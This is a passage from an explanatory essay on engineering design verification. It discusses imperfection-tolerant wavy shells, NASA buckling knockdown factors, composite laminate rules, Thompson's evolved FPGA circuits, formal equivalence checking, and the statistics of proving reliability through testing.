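In simulation, the best wavy shell with a flaw carried 13 times as much load as the circular one with a flaw. It used about 21% more material, because a wavy wall is longer than a round one. It weighed 5.1 g, and its calculated buckling load was the weight of about 1.5 tonnes.

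The comparison puts the circular shell at a disadvantage because Ning deliberately chose a pessimistic flaw. Real flaws seldom match the worst buckling pattern so closely. At the same ratio of radius to thickness, SP-8007's formula for plain metal cylinders would give a knockdown factor of about 0.48, well above the 0.27 in the simulation. In ordinary production, the wavy shell might therefore carry less than 13 times as much as the circular one, though even a perfect circular shell would carry less than a third of the wavy shell's load.

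The factor of 0.99 is also based on the same kind of flaw that the search used in its score. When Ning doubled the flaw's height, the best shell's factor fell only to 0.98, but that of the 11-point shell in the table fell to 0.85. Ning also ran a separate search with the first four buckling patterns as flaws, instead of only the first, and its designs had buckling loads only 3% lower. Neither check covers a dent, a thin patch or an uneven load.

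An engineer could get much of the benefit without an evolutionary search. Ning calculated that shells with regular corrugations reached a critical stress of about 220 MPa, compared with 310 MPa for the best wavy shell. Regular corrugations can be described with only two numbers and might be easier to make.

### What happened when researchers built them

Manufacturing may leave bigger flaws in a complicated shape than in a simple one. Ning reports an earlier example by the French researchers Jullien and Araar, who built two nickel shells of nearly the same thickness, one circular and the other with 22 flutes around its circumference.

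| Shell | Largest measured flaw (wall thicknesses) | Collapse load (kN) | Share of calculated perfect load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 0.1 | 11.0 | 75% |
| Fluted | About 3 | 14.2 | 77% |

The two shells lost almost the same percentage of their strength, even though the fluted shell's flaws were about 30 times as large. This is decent evidence that the fluted shape tolerated its flaws, but also that it was hard to make accurately. In Ning's simulations, where both shells had flaws one wall thickness high, the fluted shell kept 90% of its strength and the circular one 36%. An engineer who compared designs only at equal flaw sizes would miss the difference in how accurately a workshop can build them.

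Ning then built specimens of the best composite design and measured their shapes from photographs. According to the thesis, simulations that included the measured flaws closely matched the compression tests. In *Experiments on imperfection insensitive axially loaded cylindrical shells*, Ning and Pellegrino (2017) conclude that the tests confirmed the low sensitivity to flaws, and that the wavy shells were less sensitive and carried more load than circular ones.

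This is good evidence against the strongest version of Thompson's warning. Optimisation produced a structure that was both stronger and less sensitive, because sensitivity was part of the score. But the tests covered only one wavy design, at one small size, from one laboratory. They could have exposed a serious error in the simulation, but they can't establish how weak the worst of a thousand factory-made shells would be. SP-8007's curve has faults, but its data include many badly made cylinders from different makers.

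The wavy shell also broke no binding requirement. The data for circular cylinders don't cover it, so a designer who used a factor of 0.99 would depart from a guideline. For an aircraft, the FAA would probably treat it as new structure and want tests to ultimate load.

### How NASA began to replace its own factors

NASA had its own reasons to move away from the old curve. Lower factors mean thicker walls, and a heavier rocket carries less payload. In 2007 it set up the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project to derive new factors from detailed computer models. The 2020 revision describes the approach:

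1. Build a detailed model and check it against tests of real cylinders. Its predicted buckling load should be within 10% of the measured one.
2. Measure the flaws that the intended manufacturing process leaves.
3. Run the model with those flaws on a range of designs that covers everything the factor will apply to.
4. Compare the results with a simpler calculation, and choose a factor low enough for every design in the range.

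The flaws often have a recognisable pattern. NASA gives the example of a tank section with a radius of 4.2 m, made from eight curved panels welded together. The wall sagged inwards by about 23 mm, ten times the thickness of the skin, at each weld. Other cylinders made from panels have similar patterns, so designers can roughly predict a new cylinder's flaws before anyone builds it.

NASA also splits the factor into parts. Suppose the simple formula gives 1,000 kN for a ribbed cylinder. A detailed model of the perfect structure, including its welds, gives 900 kN, and the same model with measured flaws gives 765 kN. The factor is 0.90 for structural details and 0.85 for flaws, and their product is 0.765. An engineer who starts from the simple formula uses the product, while one who starts from the detailed model uses only 0.85, because that model already includes the welds. Engineers using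 the traditional method often apply the same factor to either result. A factor of 0.65 would reduce the detailed result to 585 kN and count the welds twice.

NASA has used this kind of analysis on hardware that flew. For the casings of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, engineers modelled the measured shape and compared the results with a full-scale buckling test. The boosters were lighter than the traditional factor would have made them and still had a positive margin. NASA also analysed parts of the shuttle's lightweight external tank with flaws included, and later qualification tests showed safe margins. Both times, engineers departed from a guideline with the approval of NASA, which had written it, and they had direct evidence about the hazard it addressed.

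Hilburger warns that relaxing the factors is risky because a very cautious factor may also protect a structure from other effects that nobody has listed, such as rib crippling or local skin buckling. The project therefore studied those effects separately before it lowered the margin. This risk is the best argument for keeping an old rule even when its stated purpose no longer seems to justify it, and it applies equally to bracket F. Even if the company shows that the 2.0 mm clause was written to prevent buckling, departing from it might remove some accidental protection against corrosion.

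The possible mass savings are useful but not enormous. *Buckling Design and Imperfection Sensitivity of Sandwich Composite Launch-Vehicle Shell Structures* (Schultz) covers four structures with composite skins over a honeycomb core. NASA developed its 1960s knockdown factors without testing any composite specimens. Raising the factor from 0.6 to 0.9 changed the mass of the optimised designs by 6.1% to 19.6%. Simulations using flaws measured on a large composite cylinder suggested that new recommendations could save 4% to 19% on many such shells.

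A company that wanted to use a wavy shell on a rocket could follow NASA's method, but it would first need to know what flaws its own factory leaves in wavy shells several metres wide. It couldn't learn this from measurements of shells 7 cm wide.

### The rules for stacking fibres

Composite parts such as Ning's shells consist of thin layers, or plies, of parallel fibres set in resin. A ply is stiff along its fibres and weak across them. In Ning's material the stiffness was 127.9 gigapascals (GPa) along the fibres and 6.5 GPa across them. Designers therefore stack plies at several angles, and they commonly follow three guidelines:

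- *The 10% rule.* At least 10% of the fibres should run in each of four directions: 0°, +45°, −45° and 90°.
- *Symmetry.* The lower half of the stack should mirror the upper half.
- *Balance.* Every ply at a positive angle should have a partner at the matching negative angle.

Designers keep laminates symmetric and balanced because an asymmetric stack may warp as it cools after curing and may bend when pulled, and an unbalanced one may skew sideways. The 10% rule mainly provides fibres to carry loads the designer didn't foresee.

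An evolutionary search does not do that by default. If its only load case is a pull along the 0° direction, it will put every fibre in that direction. The table compares the resulting laminate with one that just satisfies the 10% rule and with the one Ning used, which had equal numbers of plies at 0°, +60° and −60°. The figures follow from Ning's measured ply properties and standard laminate theory.

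| Laminate | Stiffness at 0° (GPa) | Stiffness in the weakest direction (GPa) | Strain under an unexpected 40 MPa sideways pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plies at 0° | 128 | 6.5 | 0.62% |
| 70% at 0°, 10% in each other direction | 97 | 25 | 0.16% |
| 0°, +60°, −60° in equal shares | 51 | 51 | 0.08% |

A typical carbon-epoxy ply cracks between its fibres at a strain of roughly 0.5%, so the first laminate would probably split. Following the rule reduces stiffness in the main direction by 24% and makes the laminate nearly four times as stiff sideways.

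Ning's laminate breaks the 10% rule because it has no fibres at 90° or 45°. Yet it is equally stiff in every direction within its plane, and that stiffness is twice the lowest stiffness of the laminate that just complies. A designer could replace the rule with a constraint on stiffness, for example at least 25 GPa in every direction. The search could then use any fibre angles and would still reject the all-0° laminate. Abdalla, Kassapoglou and Gürdal proposed a similar constraint in 2009, using numbers that describe a laminate's overall stiffness whatever its fibre angles.

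But stiffness may not be the rule's only purpose. Plies at 45° also help stop a bolt from tearing out through the edge of a panel, which a minimum stiffness requirement does not directly address. An engineer who drops the rule in a bolted part should also test the joint.

### A lay-up that breaks symmetry without warping

Symmetry is easier to replace, because its purpose has an exact mathematical form. A ply's contribution to the coupling between stretching and bending is its stiffness multiplied by a weight that depends on its position. In a stack of eight equal plies, the weights run from −7 to 7. A second set of weights governs how the stack bends. The stack below has four plies at +45° and four at −45°:

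| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | +45° | −45° | −45° | +45° | −45° | +45° | +45° | −45° |
| Weight for coupling | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weight for bending | 37 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |

The stack isn't symmetric, since the top ply is at +45° and the bottom one at −45°. However, the coupling weights of the +45° plies (−7, −1, 3 and 5) add up to zero, and so do those of the −45° plies. In theory, the laminate therefore stays flat as it cools and doesn't bend when pulled, which is what the symmetry rule is meant to ensure.

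In this eight-ply sequence, the tendencies of the +45° and −45° plies to twist the laminate when it bends also cancel out, which can't happen in a symmetric stack of the same plies. They cancel because the bending weights of each set of plies add up to 64. In a symmetric stack, the +45° plies in each half would need weights adding up to 32, and no two of 37, 19, 7 and 1 do. Caprino and Crivelli-Visconti described the sequence in 1982.

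The twisting can affect buckling, and NASA warns that it can be significant in thin laminates even when they are symmetric and balanced. Ning's laminate is both, but its two outermost plies are at +60° and have more effect on bending than the −60° plies beneath them, in a ratio of 19 to 7. Making a laminate symmetric and balanced therefore does not guarantee that it is free of unwanted coupling.

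Genetic algorithms suit laminate design because ply angles come in discrete steps and their order matters. But researchers using them have often kept the design rules. In a 1993 study, Le Riche and Haftka used a genetic algorithm to maximise a laminate's buckling load and built symmetry and balance into its encoding of each candidate. Requiring symmetry also makes the search much smaller. Eight plies with four possible angles can be arranged in 65,536 ways, but only 256 of them are symmetric. Without the symmetry rule, a search would have to calculate each candidate's coupling and reject those with too much.

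### Stronger laminates and sensitivity to flaws

NASA's review of composite cylinders contains evidence for and against Thompson. Geier and colleagues found that changing the order of the plies could give a laminate twice the buckling load of one that is equally stiff in all directions. Khot and Venkayya found that laminates with optimised buckling loads were more sensitive to flaws. But according to NASA, designers can tailor a laminate to both raise its buckling load and make it less sensitive to flaws. As with the wavy shells, the outcome depends on whether the search takes flaws into account.

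Those flaws have to include the ones particular to composites, such as gaps between neighbouring strips of fibre, overlapping plies, wandering fibres and varying thickness. Narrow gaps reduced the buckling load of very thin laboratory cylinders by 2% to 11%. A search that accounts only for a cylinder's roundness could choose a laminate that is unusually sensitive to gaps.

In 2021, Stephen Tsai of Stanford University described a family of laminates called "double-double", which drops the conventional angles. The designer chooses two angles, φ and ψ, and repeats a block of four plies at +φ, −φ, +ψ and −ψ. Each block is balanced, but the stack isn't symmetric, and it breaks the 10% rule for most choices of φ and ψ.

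Repeating the block reduces warping. A laminate of *n* blocks has *n* times the coupling of one block, but the effect of coupling depends on its size relative to the square of the laminate's thickness, which grows as *n*². The relative coupling therefore falls as 1/*n*, so a stack of eight blocks has an eighth of the relative coupling of a single block. Thick laminates can come close to behaving like symmetric ones, but a thin skin with only two blocks keeps half the relative coupling and may still warp.

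The regular pattern also lets a designer make a panel thinner by removing whole blocks, without rearranging the remaining plies to restore symmetry. But a manufacturer whose strength data come from panels with conventional angles would need new tests for holes, joints and impact damage before using unconventional angles in an aircraft.

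## Experiments on evolved circuits

Chips of the same model differ slightly. A gate may switch a little faster on one chip than on another, and temperature changes its speed on both. Digital designers follow rules that stop these differences from affecting the result. An evolutionary search follows those rules only if its engineers build them in. In the 1990s, a British researcher left them out to see what would evolve.

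### The rules of synchronous design

A logic gate is physically an amplifier. Its output voltage swings to the top or bottom of its range, which engineers read as 1 or 0, but on the way it is briefly neither. Synchronous design, the usual method for digital circuits, has three rules for dealing with that interval:

- *A common clock.* Registers, the parts that store bits, all update on the tick of a shared signal.
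- *Settled signals only.* Every gate between two registers must finish switching before the next tick.
- *No analogue effects.* The design can't depend on in-between voltages or on the exact length of a delay. A gate's output may feed back to its own input only through a register.

Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds (ns). On the slowest chip the manufacturer sells, at the highest permitted temperature, a signal takes 7 ns to get through the gates, and the register needs a steady input for 1 ns before the tick. That leaves 2 ns to spare. On a fast, cool chip, the signal arrives after 4 ns and stays steady until the tick. Both registers store the same bit, which an engineer can predict from the logic alone.

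In a circuit without a clock, delays can change the output. If an AND gate receives a signal and that signal's inverse, its output should always be 0, because the two can't both be 1. But the inverter takes a moment to respond, so when the signal rises from 0 to 1, the gate briefly receives two 1s and puts out a short pulse. In a synchronous circuit, the pulse dies away before the next clock tick, but an unclocked circuit might respond to the pulse, whose length varies from chip to chip.

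Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, measured how much delays vary between chips. They loaded the same hand-designed loop of gates onto four chips of the same model. The loop oscillated at 9.37 MHz on the slowest chip and 9.91 MHz on the fastest, a difference of 6%.

A manufacturer guarantees that its chips will behave as the logic predicts over a stated range of conditions, as long as the designer keeps to the timing limits. The drawback, according to Gordon and Bentley in *On Evolvable Hardware*, is that digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation. The synchronous rules are design guidelines whose purpose is known, unlike that of bracket F's thickness clause.

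### A tone detector with no clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reports the best-known experiment in breaking these rules. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose gates and connections a computer can rearrange by loading a string of bits. The chip had 4,096 cells, each able to perform a simple logic function and connect to its four neighbours. The search could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

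The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output steady at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 ns, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 1,000,000 ns.

The population was 50 strings of bits, random at first. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip and fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltage during one tone and during the other. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because he checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a 1, so small improvements did not raise the score.

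At generation 220, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that made no sense as digital logic. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing their outputs at 0 or 1, one after another, and keeping each change that did not harm the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells were left unfixed. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing one such cell, whose output was not connected to anything, badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic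 coupling.

He and Paul Layzell later spent months analysing the circuit. They found that it went completely still within 20 ns of the input going high, yet within 200 ns of the input going low again, the output correctly showed how long the pulse had lasted. They suspected that a tiny electrical charge somewhere on the chip was slowly changing in the meantime, but couldn't confirm it. But unlike a five-second test, the analysis gave them grounds to argue that the circuit was very unlikely to start misbehaving after months of normal operation, because each high pulse reset the whole circuit to the same state.

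### Other temperatures and other chips

The tone detector evolved while the temperature of the chip's case was within 5°C of about 31°C. Whitley and his colleagues evolved a simpler circuit, an oscillator, on a modern FPGA and also tested it under new conditions.

| Circuit | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone detector | Case at 43°C | Output briefly dropped to 0 volts at times during the 10 kHz tone |
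| Thompson's tone detector | Case at 23.5°C | Output briefly rose to 5 volts at times during the 1 kHz tone |
| Thompson's tone detector | Different area of the same chip | Score fell by about 7% |
| Whitley's oscillator | Two other chips of the same model | No output |
| Whitley's oscillator | A third chip | Stronger signal at a completely different frequency |
| Whitley's oscillator | Heated to 62°C | Frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, then the output stopped |
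| Whitley's oscillator | Cooled to 7°C | No output for several minutes, until the chip warmed up |

The tone detector worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, and its performance worsened gradually outside that range. Retellings sometimes exaggerate its fragility. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, says it worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory. In the 1996 paper, Thompson only predicted trouble on other chips, but Gordon and Bentley confirm that the design did not transfer to a different FPGA.

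The oscillator is weaker evidence, since even on its own chip its frequency drifted up to 100 Hz from the target. But the hand-made loop ran on all four chips with only a 6% spread, so ordinary variation between chips doesn't have to stop a circuit from working. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), separate work at Bell Labs, also found that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on the temperature and the individual piece of silicon.

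### Scoring on five chips at once

Thompson's remedy was to test the circuits under a wider range of conditions. He listed those that affected the tone detector, including temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture and position on the chip. Gordon and Bentley describe how he further evolved the final population from the first experiment on five FPGAs held at the limits of these conditions. The engineers who evolved the ST5 antenna and the wavy shells also tested for robustness, but with simulated flaws rather than real ones.

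Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases, which is encouraging. However, Gordon and Bentley's account of the experiment doesn't quantify the robustness or give results for a sixth chip not used in the scoring. Without such a result, it is unclear whether the evolved circuit suits this model of chip in general or only the five chips used in the scoring.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, gave the circuit a 6 MHz clock signal, which evolution could use or ignore. The candidates again had to work across the range of conditions. According to Gordon and Bentley, the winning circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation of the design behaved exactly like the real chip. This is the best evidence that the design would work on unseen chips, because the simulation includes none of an individual chip's peculiarities. It isn't conclusive,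 because the simulation also showed many short-lived pulses, which might differ on a chip with different delays.

The evolved circuits tolerated temperature changes and manufacturing differences only when these were part of the score. The first circuit did generalise to new frequencies. Although it had evolved with only two tones, it gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. Engineers can't count on evolved circuits to generalise like this. Gordon and Bentley cite experiments by Miller and Thomson on a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has only 64 possible inputs. When the score covered only some of these inputs, the search never produced a circuit that got all 64 right, even if the researchers drew a fresh selection for every generation.

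Testing on more chips and under more conditions takes longer, but faster equipment has made this less of an obstacle. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the tone experiment on a current chip, using a set-up that could load over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier set-ups.

### Proving that two circuits do the same thing

For a circuit that follows the synchronous rules, engineers can often replace sampling with proof. Formal equivalence checking proves that two circuits give the same output for every possible input. It suits a search program that starts from a trusted circuit and tries to shrink it.

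Suppose the trusted circuit has two gates. An OR gate combines inputs *a* and *b*, and an AND gate combines the result with *a* again. A search program proposes to replace both gates with a plain wire from *a* to the output. The check goes like this:

1. Feed the same *a* and *b* to both circuits.
2. Connect their outputs to an XOR gate, which gives 1 only when they differ.
3. Have a solver program look for any input that makes the XOR gate give 1. The circuits could differ in two ways. The original could give 1 while *a* is 0, but the AND gate rules that out. Or it could give 0 while *a* is 1, but then the OR gate gives 1, the AND gate receives two 1s, and the output is 1.
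4. Since neither can happen, the circuits are equivalent.

If the program had proposed a wire from *b*, the solver would have returned a counterexample. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1, the original gives 0 and the wire gives 1. A test that used only equal values of *a* and *b* would have missed the error.

Here an engineer could try all four input combinations. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 inputs, which has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations. Testing them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years. A solver doesn't have to test each one, because each step of its argument can rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

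Proving that two circuits are equivalent is much easier when both are synchronous, because the checker can pair up their registers and compare the gates between them one block at a time. Thompson's first circuit has no registers, and its loops make the output depend on delays, so a checker has no fixed logic function to compare.

Multiplication is hard even for solvers. *RTLREX* (2026), a system that reconstructs readable circuit descriptions from networks of gates, uses algebra for the multipliers that direct checking can't handle. With bits written as the numbers 0 and 1, an AND gate computes *ab* and an OR gate computes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The two-gate circuit therefore computes

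*a*(*a* + *b* − *ab*) = *a*² + *ab* − *a*²*b*.

Because *a* is either 0 or 1, *a*² equals *a*, and the expression reduces to *a* + *ab* − *ab*, which is *a*. The proposed wire also outputs *a*, so subtracting its output leaves zero, which proves the circuits equivalent.

The word "equivalence" can refer to a test result rather than a proof. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research, uses it for a simulation test of an arithmetic circuit. The circuit's output exactly matched a reference program's on ten random blocks of data, a few extreme cases and the data used for scoring. The result holds only if the surrounding system loads each block's weights in exactly eight clock cycles, as the test always did.

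### AlphaEvolve's change to a Google chip

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions go into the next round. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and report that it rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in the circuit, which engineers had already heavily optimised. The chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU.

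Removing the unneeded *b* from the two-gate circuit is a small example of the same kind of change. The change breaks no design rule, because the new circuit is still synchronous and computes the same function. The gain was also modest, and Google's ordinary design software, which runs at a later stage, found the same saving on its own. The 2025 paper says that the change had to pass "robust verification methods", but doesn't say whether these included a formal proof.

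Google's approval of this circuit doesn't extend to everything AlphaEvolve writes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) used it to speed up software that computes on encrypted data. A programmer reviews the best version by hand before adding it to the library, because automatically checking that the old and new code do the same thing is, for this purpose, "currently an unsolved research problem". Software is much harder to compare than a block of gates between two registers, because it can repeat a step any number of times and change what is in memory, while the block has a fixed number of input bits and no loops.

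### Radio chips, where engineers have to measure

A radio-frequency amplifier has to provide enough gain across a band of frequencies, rather than produce a list of correct 0s and 1s, and the shape of the metal on the chip affects that gain. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the electrical behaviour of almost any flat metal pattern. The predictions were quick enough for a program to search for a pattern that did a required job. The resulting patterns look like random blotches, and the researchers admit that people can't really understand them.

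Engineers can check an evolved circuit pattern by simulating it with a slower, more accurate program, or by making the chip and measuring it, as Karahan's team did with an amplifier. Neither method proves that the design is correct. The measurements cover only the chips tested, at the chosen frequencies and temperatures.

These designs are still probably less fragile than Thompson's first circuit. The search used a model of the metal rather than a real chip, so it couldn't exploit a chip's quirks, though it could exploit errors in the model. Gordon and Bentley mention analogue circuits that John Koza's group evolved in a simulator and that couldn't be built, because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Those circuits also evolved at a simulated 27°C, and the score didn't reward working at any other temperature.

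### What a proof leaves out

An equivalence proof compares logic and assumes that every signal settles before the next clock tick, so engineers have to check the timing separately. In the arithmetic circuit from *Infinity Machine*, the clock cycle was 600 picoseconds and the slowest signal arrived 5.2 picoseconds before its deadline. That is a margin of 0.9%, about the same as bracket F's stress margin. Unless the timing model already allows for ageing, a 1% slowdown from ageing would make the circuit store wrong bits, even though its logic would still be provably correct.

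Chips slow down and wear out. A document on FPGAs from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory covers several ageing mechanisms separately from the design process. Current gradually moves metal atoms along a wire until it breaks, the thin insulation inside transistors fails, and some transistors switch more slowly after years under voltage. The document also covers radiation. A single particle can flip a stored bit, and in many FPGAs the stored bits include the configuration, so the particle can change the circuit itself. A proof about the original circuit would then not apply to the one on the chip.

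A proof that a circuit meets its specification is also only as reliable as that specification. *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (2026) checks new versions of a TPU arithmetic block against an "executable contract", a program that defines the correct output for every input. For the multiplier, the new contract is 319 lines long and the circuit description is 336, so the contract leaves nearly as much room for mistakes. If the contract rounds a number incorrectly, a circuit that passes the proof will round it incorrectly too.

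The two-gate circuit may contain such a mistake, since its output doesn't depend on *b* even though *b* is connected. The designer may have meant to combine the OR gate's output with a third input, *c*, and connected *a* by accident. The checker would still pass the plain wire as equivalent, and simplifying the circuit would remove the odd pair of gates that might have led an engineer to notice the error.

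## What a test campaign can establish

A solver can prove that two circuits compute the same thing, but nobody can prove in that way that an aluminium bracket will hold. The company's case for bracket F has to rest on calculations and tests. Suppose its engineers bolt one specimen to a rig, pull it with the ultimate load of 15 kN for three seconds, and it holds. They might cite that result for any of four claims:

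| Claim | What it takes |
|---|---|
| This bracket survived 15 kN | One test |
| Brackets built this way will survive 15 kN | Many specimens, or a few at a higher load and good knowledge of how much strength varies |
| The design works in all its operating conditions | Tests across those conditions, or a model that engineers can trust between the tested points |
| Failures in service will be rarer than a stated rate | Failure-free running for about three times the average interval that the rate implies, for 95% confidence |

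### Twenty-nine brackets or 299

Say that a fraction *R* of all brackets built this way would survive 15 kN. If the company picks *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* survive is *R*ⁿ. With *R* at 0.9, 29 brackets would all survive only 4.7% of the time, so 29 clean tests are good evidence that *R* is higher than that. For confidence *C*, the company needs *R*ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives

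*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

At 95% confidence, the company needs 29 trials without a failure to show 90% reliability, 299 to show 99%, and 2,995 to show 99.9%. Each additional nine in the reliability target requires about ten times as many brackets.

The 95% describes the test campaign. A design that is 99% reliable or worse would pass all 299 trials at most 5% of the time. But a design that is 99.9% reliable still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. The company could plan from the start to allow one failure, but it would then need 473 trials. If it changes the design after a failure, it has to restart the count from zero. The formula also assumes that these test results played no part in choosing the design.

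The tested brackets also have to be a fair sample of production. Testing twenty-nine brackets that the company's best machinist finished by hand would provide little evidence about the ones that fly. NASA defines a prototype for testing as hardware made from the same drawings as the flight hardware, with the same materials, tooling, processes and inspection methods, by equally competent people.

### A-basis and B-basis values

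Aviation uses the same percentages for the strength of materials. Section 25.613 requires the 99% value for a single load-carrying member and the 90% value for structure with a backup. Engineers call these A-basis and B-basis values, names that come from older military handbooks of material data.

The zero-failure formula gives one way to find A-basis and B-basis values. If a laboratory breaks 299 specimens, the lowest strength it measures is an A-basis value, because there is less than a 5% chance that all 299 came from the strongest 99% of the material. The lowest of 29 is a B-basis value. This works for any distribution of strengths.

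Laboratories can test fewer specimens if the strengths follow a normal distribution. They take the average and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple shrinks as the sample grows. The table uses the milled aluminium from the earlier example and assumes that every sample has an average of 280 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa.

| Specimens | Multiple for A-basis | A-basis value (MPa) | Multiple for B-basis | B-basis value (MPa) |
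|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.98 | 240 | 2.36 | 256 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 249 | 1.78 | 262 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 253 | 1.53 | 265 |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | 257 | 1.28 | 267 |

Bracket F has a peak stress of 248 MPa. If it is the pump's only support, ten test specimens are too few to justify that stress, and thirty specimens of the same metal are just enough. The present bracket, at 180 MPa, would pass with any of these samples. An optimised part has less margin to cover the uncertainty from a small sample.

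The eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* also allows a company to use a higher design value if it tests a specimen of each item before use ("premium selection"). But all of these values describe the metal, so they can't reveal a weakness caused by the bracket's shape.

### Fewer brackets at a higher load

Few companies would break 299 brackets to approve one part. Engineers can instead test a few specimens at a higher load, if they know how much strength varies.

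If the strength of bracket F varies as much as that of its metal, with a standard deviation of 3.6% of the average, the average must be at least 16.4 kN for 99% of brackets to exceed 15 kN. If the average were exactly 16.4 kN, 95% of brackets would break below 17.3 kN, so a single bracket that survives 17.3 kN supports the same claim as 299 brackets that survive 15 kN. The FAA's extra 15% for metals gives nearly the same load, 17.25 kN. The printed aluminium, with a standard deviation of 5.4%, would need a test load of 18.6 kN.

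The assumption about scatter takes the place of testing 298 brackets, so it needs good evidence, and F's thin wall makes it doubtful. If the wall buckles before the metal breaks, the bracket's strength depends on the wall's thickness as well as the metal. A flat wall's buckling stress varies with the square of its thickness, so making the wall 0.1 mm too thin lowers that stress by 7% for a 3.0 mm wall and 11% for a 1.8 mm wall. In that case, scatter figures from thicker brackets would be too low for F.

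### Testing across the operating envelope

The tests don't cover conditions that the rig didn't reproduce. Suppose five factors affect the bracket: load direction, temperature, humidity, vibration frequency and age. With three levels of each, there are 243 combinations, and testing them all would take 243 brackets.

Engineers often test a design only at the extremes of its operating conditions. A hot bracket is weaker than a cool one, so a bracket that survives at the highest temperature should also survive at lower ones. This reasoning works only for a system whose behaviour changes smoothly and in a known direction. It would be a poor guide to the evolved circuits, some of which stopped working at temperatures nobody could have predicted. It can fail even for a bracket, because a vibration test at only the lowest and highest frequencies would miss a resonance between them, and changing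 the bracket's shape moves the resonance.

Engineers can also draw the test conditions at random, in proportion to how often they occur in service. Then 299 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the bracket works in at least 99% of uses. But a condition that occurs in one use in a thousand has a 74% chance of never appearing in those trials, and many dangerous conditions are rare.

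### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for the most dangerous failures of aircraft systems is less than one per billion flight hours. The FAA doesn't apply this target to brackets, whose strength it judges by loads and material values, but it illustrates the limits of testing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is *e*^(−λ*T*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, that chance must be at most 5%, so *T* must be at least 3.0/λ. For a rate of one per billion hours, this requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years.

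The target is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if the target were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail once in 10 billion hours on average, so the first failure in a test of one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

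They also considered whether engineers could test, fix each bug, and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 71 times.

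Skipping the idle time between inputs shortens testing for only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand, and only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. An observer who thinks another million hours is likely after such a test must have already believed, before the test, that the system was very reliable.

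### Later replies

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the argument held when they revisited it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, but the results depend on whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. They also wrote that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and is not fixed at one in 10,000 or 100,000, as the earlier paper was commonly read to say.

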